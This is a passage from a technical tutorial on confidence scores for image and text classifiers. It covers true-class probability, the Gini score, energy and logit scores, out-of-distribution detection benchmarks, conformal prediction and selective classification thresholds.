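Both guarantees hold because the softmax probabilities add to 1. If the true class has more than 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so the network predicts the true class. The K probabilities average 1/K, so the largest is at least 1/K. If the true class has less than 1/K, another class must have the largest probability, and the network predicts that class. In their 2020 paper, Corbière and colleagues add the condition that the label is right.

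When TCP is between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities for cat, dog and horse, in that order, for a photograph of a cat. The outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) both have a TCP of 0.40, but the first predicts "cat" and the second predicts "dog". With three or more classes, these limits cannot be tightened. For example, (0.49, 0.51, 0) is an error with a TCP just below 1/2, and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is correct with a TCP just above 1/3. With two classes, the limits coincide, so TCP separates right from wrong perfectly. The uncertain range widens as classes are added, and with 1,000 classes it runs from 0.001 to 0.5.

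Corbière and colleagues find that right and wrong predictions overlap very little in this range, and they suggest overconfidence as a possible reason. Overconfidence would reduce the overlap, because a correct prediction has a TCP equal to its MSP and so falls in the range only if its MSP is 1/2 or less, while an error has a TCP of at most 1 − MSP. At an MSP of 0.95, TCP is therefore 0.95 if the prediction is right and at most 0.05 if it is wrong. Confident errors distort a ranking by MSP the most, and they are the easiest errors to separate from correct predictions using TCP.

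### How the label produces the separation

Corbière and colleagues compare histograms of MSP and TCP for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap considerably with MSP and very little with TCP. The histogram of correct predictions is the same for both, because TCP equals MSP whenever the prediction is correct. TCP changes only the scores of wrong predictions, which requires knowing which predictions are wrong. A score equal to MSP for correct predictions and 0 for wrong ones would separate them even better, but like TCP, it can't be computed without the labels.

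The 2020 paper's comparison with entropy has the same weakness. Corbière and colleagues point out that, with the true class listed first, a correct prediction with probabilities (0.65, 0.34, 0.01) has the same entropy as a wrong one with (0.34, 0.65, 0.01). The two outputs also have the same MSP and Gini score. Their TCPs, 0.65 and 0.34, differ only because TCP uses the label.

Dividing TCP by MSP removes the remaining overlap, because the ratio is 1 when the prediction is correct and less than 1 when it is wrong, ties aside. For the two cat photographs with a TCP of 0.40, the ratio is 1 for the correct prediction and 0.40/0.55 ≈ 0.73 for the error. The softmax denominators cancel, so the ratio equals exp(z_true − z_predicted), where z is a class's logit.

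The ratio therefore contains only the correctness label and a measure of how far each error was from the right answer. Corbière and colleagues expected it to be harder to learn than TCP because its target value is the same for every correct prediction.

### What a second model learns

Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the true-class probability without the label. The network takes the classifier's internal features as input and is trained with a squared-error loss. We can derive from the definitions what such a network would learn under ideal conditions.

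For a given input, let q_i be the softmax probability of class i and p_i its posterior probability. The softmax output is fixed but the label is uncertain, so TCP equals q_i with probability p_i. If the second model predicts the number c, its expected squared error is

Σ p_i (q_i − c)²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best prediction:

c = Σ p_i q_i

This sum is the expected TCP for the input, so it minimises expected squared error. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) proves this for conditional means in general.

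A model reaches this value only with unlimited data and enough flexibility. If it sees only some features of the input, it learns the average of the sum over all inputs that share those features. It must also be trained on examples the classifier has not seen. A classifier that has memorised its training images has a higher TCP on them than on new images, so a model trained to predict TCP from those same images will tend to predict too high a value for new ones.

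Expected TCP is related to the chance that the prediction is right, but not equal to it. The softmax probabilities for the cat photograph are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse. If 90% of such photographs show cats, 5% dogs and 5% horses, the chance that "cat" is right is 0.90 and the expected TCP is 0.62. If 40% show cats, 50% dogs and 10% horses, both are 0.40, so the expected TCP has fallen by only 0.22 while the chance of being right has fallen by 0.50.

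To rank errors, the second model should learn the chance that the classifier's prediction is correct, which is the posterior probability of the predicted class. It would learn this if its training target were 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

### Learning TCP when the softmax output is accurate

If the softmax output equals the posterior, expected TCP becomes Σ p_i², the Gini score. For outputs A (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) and B (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) from the comparison of MSP with entropy, a second model would learn the following values:

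| Training target | Value learned | A | B | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | posterior of the predicted class | 0.500 | 0.550 | B |
| TCP | Σ p_i q_i | 0.481 | 0.370 | A |
| TCP divided by MSP | Σ p_i q_i / MSP | 0.961 | 0.673 | A |

B is the safer prediction. MSP ranks it first without any training, but a perfectly trained predictor of TCP ranks A first, as does a predictor of the ratio.

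The mistake can be larger with more classes. Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a probability of 0.51 and another has 0.49, which gives a Gini score of 0.500. If instead one class has 0.70 and the other 999 share the rest equally, the score is 0.490. A predictor of TCP would accept the first input before the second, even though the first has a 49% chance of error and the second has a 30% chance.

### Learning TCP when the network is overconfident

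Learning TCP works much better when the network gives nearly all the probability to one class. The predicted class then contributes almost its full posterior probability to expected TCP, and the other classes contribute almost nothing. In general, expected TCP differs from the chance that the prediction is right by at most 1 − MSP.

MSP can't separate two kinds of image that both get an MSP of 0.99, even if the classifier is right on 98% of one kind and 70% of the other. The expected TCP is about 0.970 for the first kind and between 0.693 and 0.696 for the other, so a second model that can tell the two kinds apart would rank them correctly.

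TCP is thus a better training target for an overconfident network than for an accurate one. Lowering the softmax temperature before computing TCP has a similar effect to overconfidence, because it concentrates the probability on the predicted class. As the temperature approaches zero, TCP approaches the correctness label. Raising the temperature, the usual correction for overconfidence, moves TCP away from that label, so calibrating a classifier before computing TCP could make the target less useful for finding errors.

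A near-tie between two classes is particularly hard for a predictor of TCP. Suppose the network produces output A, but the true posterior is 0.90 for the predicted class and 0.08 for the runner-up. Expected TCP is then 0.489. Swapping the two posteriors lowers the chance of being right from 90% to 8%, but lowers expected TCP only to 0.472. The learned score hardly changes because the softmax probabilities of the two classes are almost equal.

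These calculations favour the correctness label as the training target, but in the experiments of Corbière and colleagues it did worse than TCP. They trained ConfidNet on the correctness label with cross-entropy loss, which also leads to the chance of being right under ideal conditions. The AUPR-error results were:

| Training target | CIFAR-10 | CamVid (road scenes, classified pixel by pixel) |
|---|---|---|
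| TCP | 49.94% | 50.51% |
| TCP divided by MSP | 48.78% | 51.35% |
| Correct or wrong | 47.95% | 48.96% |

Corbière and colleagues suggest that TCP carries more detailed information about each example, which helps when an accurate classifier makes few errors to learn from. This is plausible because, for an input like A, the correctness label is close to a coin flip, while TCP is nearly always 0.50 or 0.48, making it a much less noisy target. A model trained on few errors may gain more from the lower noise than it loses by learning a slightly different quantity. But the differences are only 1 to 2.5 points, and this comparison has no error bars. The ratio did better than TCP on CamVid, where every pixel is an example and errors are plentiful.

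### When a learned score can add to MSP

A second model can improve on MSP only if it has information that MSP lacks. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study a closely related problem: when can a second model predict a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own probabilities do? The benchmark is the loss that one would expect if the labels really followed those probabilities. For TCP, the equivalent benchmark is the Gini score, and expected TCP differs from it by

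Σ q_i (p_i − q_i)

When the softmax output equals the posterior, the difference is zero, and a predictor of TCP can learn nothing beyond the Gini score, however good its features are.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a second model can beat the benchmark only if the classifier is not multicalibrated with respect to the information the second model uses. Multicalibration means that the probabilities are accurate within every subgroup that a chosen class of functions can pick out, not just on average. Conversely, such a failure of multicalibration can be turned into a better loss predictor. Their main results are for two classes and for proper losses, which a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. One minus TCP is not a proper loss, because a forecaster minimises it on average by putting all the probability on the most likely class. They treat losses of this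 kind as an extension.

The sharp and blurred pet photographs from the discussion of calibration show such a failure. The classifier outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for all of them, but it is right on 98% of the sharp ones and 82% of the blurred ones. The Gini score is 0.815 for every photograph, whereas expected TCP is 0.883 for the sharp ones and 0.747 for the blurred ones. A second model that can detect blur would therefore rank the sharp photographs first.

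The same information could correct the classifier instead. If its output were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for sharp photographs and (0.82, 0.09, 0.09) for blurred ones, MSP would rank the photographs correctly without a second model. Gollakota and colleagues make this point about networks that output both a prediction and its expected loss. At the end of training, either the loss estimate adds little or the prediction could still be improved.

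A separate confidence model is still useful when nobody can retrain the classifier, or when the confidence model has information the classifier lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere but also has the patient's medical history. In their experiments, the confidence model helped more when the classifier's multicalibration error was higher, and it helped more in subgroups where the classifier was worse calibrated.

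A second model can beat the benchmark without improving the ranking, by correcting overconfident values without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that only calibration methods that use features of the input meaningfully improve the ranking.

### DOCTOR: using the Gini score directly

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) avoids training a second model. It starts from the best possible error detector, which would require knowing how likely each input is among the classifier's errors and among its correct predictions. This detector would reject an input when the ratio of the first likelihood to the second exceeds a threshold. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as rejecting an input when its true probability of error is too high, as in Chow's rule.

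Granese and colleagues argue that the probability that a classifier is wrong on a given input generally can't be learned from training examples, and that a good classifier makes too few errors to train a detector on. Their method, DOCTOR, therefore estimates this probability from the softmax output, using the Gini score in one version and MSP in the other. The Gini version amounts to predicting TCP assuming the softmax output equals the posterior, so it needs no training but can't correct the classifier's mistakes.

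The argument for the Gini score, G, rests on two bounds. If the softmax output equals the posterior, the probability of error lies between 1 − √G and 1 − G. The bounds are 0.31 and 0.52 for A, and 0.39 and 0.63 for B. Because these intervals overlap, they don't determine which prediction is safer, and the Gini score wrongly ranks A as safer than B.

If the softmax output differs from the posterior, both bounds loosen by 2√(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Even a small difference makes the bounds very loose. For the blurred photographs, with a posterior of (0.82, 0.09, 0.09), D is 0.029 nats, but the upper bound on the chance of error rises from 0.185 to 0.67, while the true value is 0.18. When D reaches 0.125 nats, the bounds loosen by 1 and no longer rule out any probability of error.

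Granese and colleagues tested the Gini score against MSP on four image datasets and three sets of written reviews. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Gini version | MSP version | Plain MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 68.5 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Amazon Fashion reviews | 89.7 | 89.7 | 87.4 |
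| Amazon Software reviews | 68.8 | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| IMDb film reviews | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.7 |

On images, the Gini score and plain MSP differ by at most 0.2 points. The Gini score appears to do better than plain MSP on the reviews, but the MSP version does as well as the Gini score there. The MSP version is equivalent to plain MSP, so their results should be identical, yet they differ by more than 25 points on CIFAR-10. The apparent advantage on reviews therefore probably comes from testing too few thresholds, as Cattelan and Silva suspect.

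Cattelan and Silva used every possible threshold in their own ImageNet tests and found that MSP did slightly better. On their normalised E-AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one, a large EfficientNet scored 0.440 with MSP and 0.449 with the Gini score. An older network, VGG16, scored 0.184 and 0.186.

DOCTOR can also use the gradient of its score to change each pixel slightly before computing the score. This requires access to the network and adds information about how the output responds to small changes in the input. It raised the AUROC of the Gini version to 95.2 on CIFAR-10 and 88.2 on CIFAR-100. The MSP version, with a temperature of 1.5, reached 94.8 and 87.4, so a large part of the improvement doesn't depend on the Gini score. Granese and colleagues had no validation data and chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change by their results on the test datasets,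 which probably makes these gains larger than they would be on new data.

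## High confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses still outputs three probabilities that add to 1 when given a photograph of a truck. The training loss depends only on the outputs for training images, so the truck's MSP depends on how the network extrapolates. AUROC for OOD detection measures how well a score such as MSP separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

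### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the MSP of such a network approaches 1 as an input moves ever further from the origin in almost any direction.

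Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and while no unit switches, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions. A straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it, so an input that moves outwards along a straight line eventually stays in one region. There, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Such ties are rare unless two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues find hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

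Suppose the logits at distance t are t × (0.3, 0.1, 0):

| t | Logits | MSP | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 10 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 50 | (15, 5, 0) | above 0.999 | 0.0005 |

The output is close to an even split at t = 1 and almost certain at t = 50, although the input has only become more extreme. Temperature scaling delays the rise but can't prevent it. With a temperature of 2, MSP at t = 100 is the same as at t = 50 without scaling.

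Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested images by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until MSP reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, and MSP still exceeded 95% for at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset. So valid images can have the same problem, though these images are unusual, since a factor of 8.1 leaves about seven in eight pixel values at the maximum.

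The softmax alone doesn't cause high confidence on inputs unlike the training data. In radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training examples, all the logits approach zero far from the data, so MSP approaches 1/K for K classes.

Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on noise to lower their confidence on inputs unlike the training data. They searched around each noise image for the variant with the highest MSP and trained the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes there. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average MSP on SVHN's house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 and raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981, while the classification error stayed about the same. It hardly helped on CIFAR-100, which contains new kinds of object photographed in the same style as the training data. The average MSP there stayed at 0.76 and AUROC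 at about 0.85.

### Entropy and ensembles

Entropy has the same problem, because it falls to zero as MSP approaches 1. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove a broader result in *Know Your Limits*. When one feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed, MSP and entropy level off, even as the input becomes less like the training data. This could happen in a table of medical measurements if someone entered a blood value in the wrong unit and made it 1,000 times too large. The proof requires every logit to depend on every feature in the region where the input ends up. If the logits also change at different rates, the MSP of a single network approaches 1.

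The result extends to ensembles and to dropout sampling, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. It also covers the variance of the class probabilities across the networks and mutual information, which is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. For ensembles, however, Ulmer and Cinà prove only that the level is fixed, and it need not be a confident one.

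Suppose five networks each assign probability 1 to one class for a distant input, three to "cat" and two to "dog". Their average output is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which has an MSP of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.67 nats. Mutual information is also 0.67 nats, because each network's own entropy is zero. An operator could detect this input at any distance. If all five networks predict "cat" with probability 1, all three measures indicate complete certainty. An ensemble's ability to detect distant inputs therefore depends on whether its members disagree on them, which the theorem does not determine. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on two interlocking crescents, large regions of constant uncertainty appeared for a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble, but were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

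### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous no matter how much data the network was trained on. A picture of a shoe is a problem for a digit classifier only because its training data included no shoes.

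A common claim is that softmax outputs can reflect noise in the labels but not the network's ignorance about unfamiliar inputs. Training fits the outputs to label frequencies, so a network can learn to output 0.5 and 0.5 where the labels are evenly split, but training gives it no target outputs where there is no data. The outputs also don't show why the network is uncertain, since the pet classifier might give (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for either a blurred photo of a cat or a photo of a truck.

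A system that only has to reject both photographs needs MSP to be lower for most unfamiliar inputs than for most familiar ones, but it doesn't need to identify the cause. Pearce and colleagues point out that MSP often meets this requirement. Softmax confidence reaches an AUROC between 75% and 99% across published tests, compared with 50% for a score that doesn't respond to unfamiliar inputs. Methods designed to measure epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

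Pearce and colleagues attribute this success partly to the arrangement of the last layer, which has one weight vector per class. A class's logit is high when the internal features of the image point in the same direction as that class's vector. In trained networks, the vectors have similar lengths and are spread roughly evenly, which leaves a large space between the classes where MSP is low. To test whether the arrangement matters, they trained a small network on three classes of digits with the last layer frozen in various positions, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. AUROC was 98.9% with evenly spread vectors and between 69.5% and 73.6% with three uneven arrangements. Classification accuracy was above 99% in every case.

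A deep network also filters out whatever doesn't help to separate its training classes. An image of a shoe contains few of the strokes and loops that a digit classifier detects, so its features tend to be weaker and to occur in unusual combinations. Both effects bring the logits closer together and lower MSP. When Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier, the patterns with the highest MSP contained shapes resembling digits.

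This account is consistent with the ReLU theorem because the theorem concerns magnified inputs. Pearce and colleagues question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar. Their argument covers ordinary images from unrelated datasets, but not images constructed to produce a high MSP.

Softmax confidence still fails on many ordinary images. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC was 87.7% for MSP and 88.4% for entropy, and entropy's largest gain was on CIFAR-100 (80.6% compared with 78.6%). A third score, which measures how common an image's internal features are among the training images, reached 92.6%. Pearce and colleagues attribute the 4.2 points between entropy and this score mainly to unfamiliar images whose features lie outside the training data but in regions where the softmax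 is still confident. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of training images, so that no score computed from the last layer could separate them. The 7.4 points are probably an overestimate because they include any inaccuracy in the third score.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better, at 99.0% for MSP and 99.5% for entropy. Their tests were probably also easier, since the five datasets were as different as satellite images, flowers and bean leaves.

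### What the softmax discards

The softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) have the same MSP and entropy. Two other scores preserve the difference. One is the largest logit, which is 2 for the first output and 12 for the second. The other is the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

It is 2.41 for the first output and 12.41 for the second. Some papers define energy with a minus sign, so that low energy means a familiar input.

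The energy score equals the largest logit minus log MSP, so for a given largest logit, a lower MSP produces a higher energy score. The logits (5, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 0) have MSPs of 0.99 and 0.50 but energy scores of 5.01 and 5.70. Giving the second output the higher score can be appropriate in OOD detection, because an image with strong signs of both a cat and a dog is not really unfamiliar. It is a mistake in misclassification detection, because the classifier gives the top two classes equal probability.

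Neither score solves the problem of distant inputs. For the logits t × (0.3, 0.1, 0), both scores are about 15 at t = 50 and keep rising as t grows. For the logits t × (−0.1, −0.3, −0.4), MSP is the same as in the first case at every distance t, but both scores fall, reaching about −5 at t = 50. Either case is consistent with the ReLU theorem.

In practice the softmax may discard very little information. If the class weight vectors have equal length and are evenly spread, they add up to zero. If the biases are also zero, the logits average zero for every input, so the logits of two inputs cannot differ only by a constant added to every class. The softmax output then determines all the logits, and the largest logit contains no extra information. The largest logit compares the top class with the average class, while MSP depends mostly on the classes with the next-largest logits. At a very high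 temperature, MSP also compares the top logit with the average, so raising the temperature should move MSP's performance towards that of the largest logit.

### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a benchmark that tests OOD detectors on fixed datasets with shared code. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the current version in *OpenOOD v1.5*. It has four sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images are either "near", such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 network, or "far", such as digits and textures. For ImageNet, the near datasets are simply the ones that detectors find harder. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

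| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet | near | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | far | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

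The largest-logit and energy scores both do better than MSP on all four far groups, by more than four points on ImageNet. On the near groups, no score leads by more than a point, and MSP is best on two of the four. An operator who mainly expects new classes that resemble the known ones would therefore gain little by replacing MSP.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) use the same results as baselines for newer methods in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Averaged over the four benchmarks, AUROC is 84.4% for MSP, 85.6% for the largest logit and 85.4% for energy. Temperature-scaled MSP falls between plain MSP and the largest logit on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, AUROC is 81.6% for plain MSP, 83.4% for temperature-scaled MSP and 84.3% for the largest logit. One would expect this if the softmax discards little information.

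The logit scores compare less favourably on false-alarm rates. With a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, MSP wrongly flags 37% of the familiar images on CIFAR-10, while the largest logit and energy each flag 48%. On ImageNet, MSP wrongly flags 57% and the other two about 50%.

Energy depends much more than MSP on the length of the feature vector. When Park and colleagues divided each image's feature vector by its length, MSP improved from 89.8% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.4% to 87.7% on ImageNet-200, while energy fell from 87.5% to 64.9% on ImageNet-200. Most of the information MSP uses thus appears to be in the direction of the feature vector, which makes the weaker features of unfamiliar images a less important part of Pearce and colleagues' explanation.

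Park and colleagues' own method, FOLD, is closely related to the Gini score. It partly removes the length of the features and recomputes the softmax. It then multiplies the probabilities of each pair of classes by the squared distance between their weight vectors, and adds the results. Probability split between two breeds of dog would usually give a lower FOLD score than probability split between a dog and a teapot. Without the distances, the score would rank images exactly as 1 minus the Gini score does. FOLD's average AUROC is 87.2%, compared with 86.1% without the distances and 87.9% for a variant that also caps unusually large activations. When the amount of length to remove is chosen automatically from familiar images alone, FOLD's average falls to 86.2%.

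### Entropy and generalised entropy

The OpenOOD tables of Zhang and colleagues and of Park and colleagues include neither entropy nor generalised entropy (GEN), a score from 2023. GEN replaces each entropy term −p log p with p^γ(1 − p)^γ, where γ is a small number such as 0.1, and adds up the terms for the most probable classes. This gives small probabilities much more weight, in order to detect slight departures from a fully confident output. A class with a probability of 0.001 contributes 2% as much as one with a probability of 0.5 in ordinary entropy, but 58% as much in GEN with γ = 0.1. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises the original GEN results as better than those of the leading methods that need no retraining. But GEN uses only the softmax output, so, like entropy, it falls to zero when one class has all the probability.

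Ordinary entropy has a small advantage over MSP in other tests. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new training loss, networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognise CIFAR-100 and SVHN images as unfamiliar. Entropy had the higher average AUROC in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 0.54 points. With the standard loss, AUROC on SVHN varied more than this between training runs, with a standard deviation of more than three points for both scores.

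The best score also varies with the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found energy best and MSP clearly worst for MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, whereas the largest logit worked well for a Swin Transformer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), MSP did better than the largest logit for a ResNet-50 tested on images from outside the ImageNet classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, MSP accepted 77.4% of the unfamiliar ones and the largest logit 80.4%, both too high for a system that must recognise new classes.

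In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared a wide range of scores and grouped the unfamiliar datasets by their measured distance from the training data. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at finding ordinary errors, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For unfamiliar images close to the training data, margin-based scores worked best with the convolutional networks. Scores based on the geometry of the internal features became more competitive as the distance grew. A system that must detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs may therefore need two scores.

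### Energy in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The operator takes labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on and computes a nonconformity score for each, which measures how badly the true label fits the network's output. The simplest score is 1 minus the true-class probability. The operator then finds a threshold that about 95% of the scores don't exceed. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds on average over inputs from the same source as the labelled examples.

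A useful method returns small sets of labels for easy inputs and larger ones for hard inputs. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* that misfit scores computed from the softmax alone do this poorly. They multiply those scores by a factor that increases with the input's energy score. A high energy score increases every label's misfit, so fewer labels stay below the limit and the set shrinks, while a low one makes the set grow.

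The motivating example uses two CIFAR-100 images. The network classifies the first correctly with an MSP of 1.0 and misclassifies the second with an MSP of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The images' energy scores are 32.49 and 14.08, a much wider gap. But MSP also gives the correctly classified image the higher score, so the example doesn't show that energy ranks errors better. The wider gap helps in this method because the factor depends on the size of the energy score.

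On CIFAR-100, the sets became smaller without losing coverage, but only when the operator required high coverage. With RAPS, a common misfit score, the average set shrank from 8.17 labels to 6.18 at 95% coverage and from 30.9 to 23.6 at 99%, but stayed at 3.13 at 90%.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues justify the factor by interpreting the energy score as the logarithm, up to a constant, of the probability the classifier assigns to the input itself. Standard training doesn't fit any such probability, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits doesn't change the loss. For the logits t × (0.3, 0.1, 0), this interpretation would make inputs more probable the further they are from the data. The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the interpretation, but it doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs. No set of pet labels contains the right answer for a truck, although a large set could still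 warn the operator if the truck's energy score is low.

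## The first experiments on detecting errors with each measure

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well MSP detects unfamiliar inputs and how well it finds a classifier's errors on ordinary test data. It found errors well on both images and text. Learned true-class probability (TCP) later improved on MSP for small image datasets but did badly on ImageNet. Entropy received much less attention, and none of these early papers has a table comparing the entropy of a single softmax output with MSP.

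### Maximum softmax probability on images

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units on MNIST, and 40-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then measured how well MSP separated correct predictions from wrong ones on the test images. All values are percentages:

| Dataset | Test error | AUROC | AUPR-error | AUPR-error of a random score | Mean MSP on errors |
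|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69 | 97 | 48 | 1.7 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 93 | 43 | 5 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 21 | 66 |

Even with a high AUROC of 97 on MNIST, a few badly ranked correct predictions can outnumber the errors because errors are so rare. The AUPR-error of 48 means that someone who first checks the digits classified with the least confidence will find, very roughly, one correct prediction for every error.

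The high mean MSP on errors doesn't prove on its own that MSP is misleading as a probability, although Hendrycks and Gimpel drew that conclusion from it. A perfectly calibrated network that gave 12% of the digits an MSP of 0.86 and the rest an MSP of 1 would misclassify 1.7% of the digits, and every error would have an MSP of 0.86.

The test with noise is better evidence. The MNIST network had an average MSP of 91% on images of random Gaussian noise, for which no digit is the right answer. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90, because most digits had an even higher MSP. The CIFAR-100 network had a higher average MSP on noise (77%) than on photographs of scenes it was not trained on (56%).

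### Text and speech

The text classifiers were small even for 2016. Most were linear models or networks with one or two layers, though one was a three-layer recurrent network that labelled parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Task | Classes | Test error (%) | AUROC (%) | Mean MSP on errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 11.9 | 82 | 74 |
| Newsgroup posts by subject | 15 | 7.3 | 89 | 53 |
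| Reuters stories by subject | 6 | 2.5 | 89 | 77 |
| Reuters stories by subject | 40 | 7.6 | 91 | 62 |
| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 45 | 3.7 | 96 | 71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 25 | 12.6 | 89 | 69 |

MSP did worst on the film reviews. With only two classes, entropy would have produced the same ranking and so the same AUROC.

The weakest result in the paper came from a test of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the *Wall Street Journal* network words from weblogs, and MSP separated them from newspaper words with an AUROC of only 61. The average MSP on the weblog words was 93%. For tweets, AUROC was 80. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblogs are much closer in style to newspapers than tweets are. Many weblog words are probably as easy to label as newspaper words, so high confidence on them would be correct. The paper doesn't report how well MSP detected the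 network's errors on weblogs, which would matter more to someone using the network to label them.

The speech experiments tested only whether MSP could detect unfamiliar recordings, because a speech recogniser outputs a sequence of sounds that can be partly right rather than simply right or wrong. The recogniser also had a "blank" class, which it predicted with high confidence at most moments, so that class was left out of the softmax. MSP then detected background noise, such as traffic or restaurant chatter, with AUROCs of 98 to 100, and Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85.

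Noise barely affected a different speech network, whose error rate was 29.7% on clean recordings and 30.4% on distorted ones. The average AUROC of MSP was only 80. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised it to 97 by adding a module that reconstructs the input from the network's internal features and learns to recognise artificial noise. Such a module is useful for detecting a faulty microphone, but an operator who only wants to avoid errors would have little reason to reject recordings that the network handles almost as well as clean ones.

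### Entropy in a footnote

Hendrycks and Gimpel mention in a footnote that they also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which they call similar to entropy. For K classes it equals

log K − entropy

For the cat photograph with an entropy of 0.83 nats, the divergence is 1.10 − 0.83 = 0.27 nats. Because log K is the same for every input, the divergence ranks predictions in the same order as negative entropy.

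The footnote reports that the AUROC and AUPR values for this score were highly correlated with those for MSP, but it gives no figures. The correlation means that both scores did well and badly on the same tasks, but one could still have been two points better on all of them.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A good ranking doesn't tell an operator where to set the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to choose an MSP threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. The operator sets the limit r and a small chance δ that the guarantee fails, then proceeds as follows:

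1. Rank a set of labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on by MSP.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the ranking, and count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate of accepted predictions.
4. If b is below r, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat from step 3 with the new counts, halving the remaining range each time.

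The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/s

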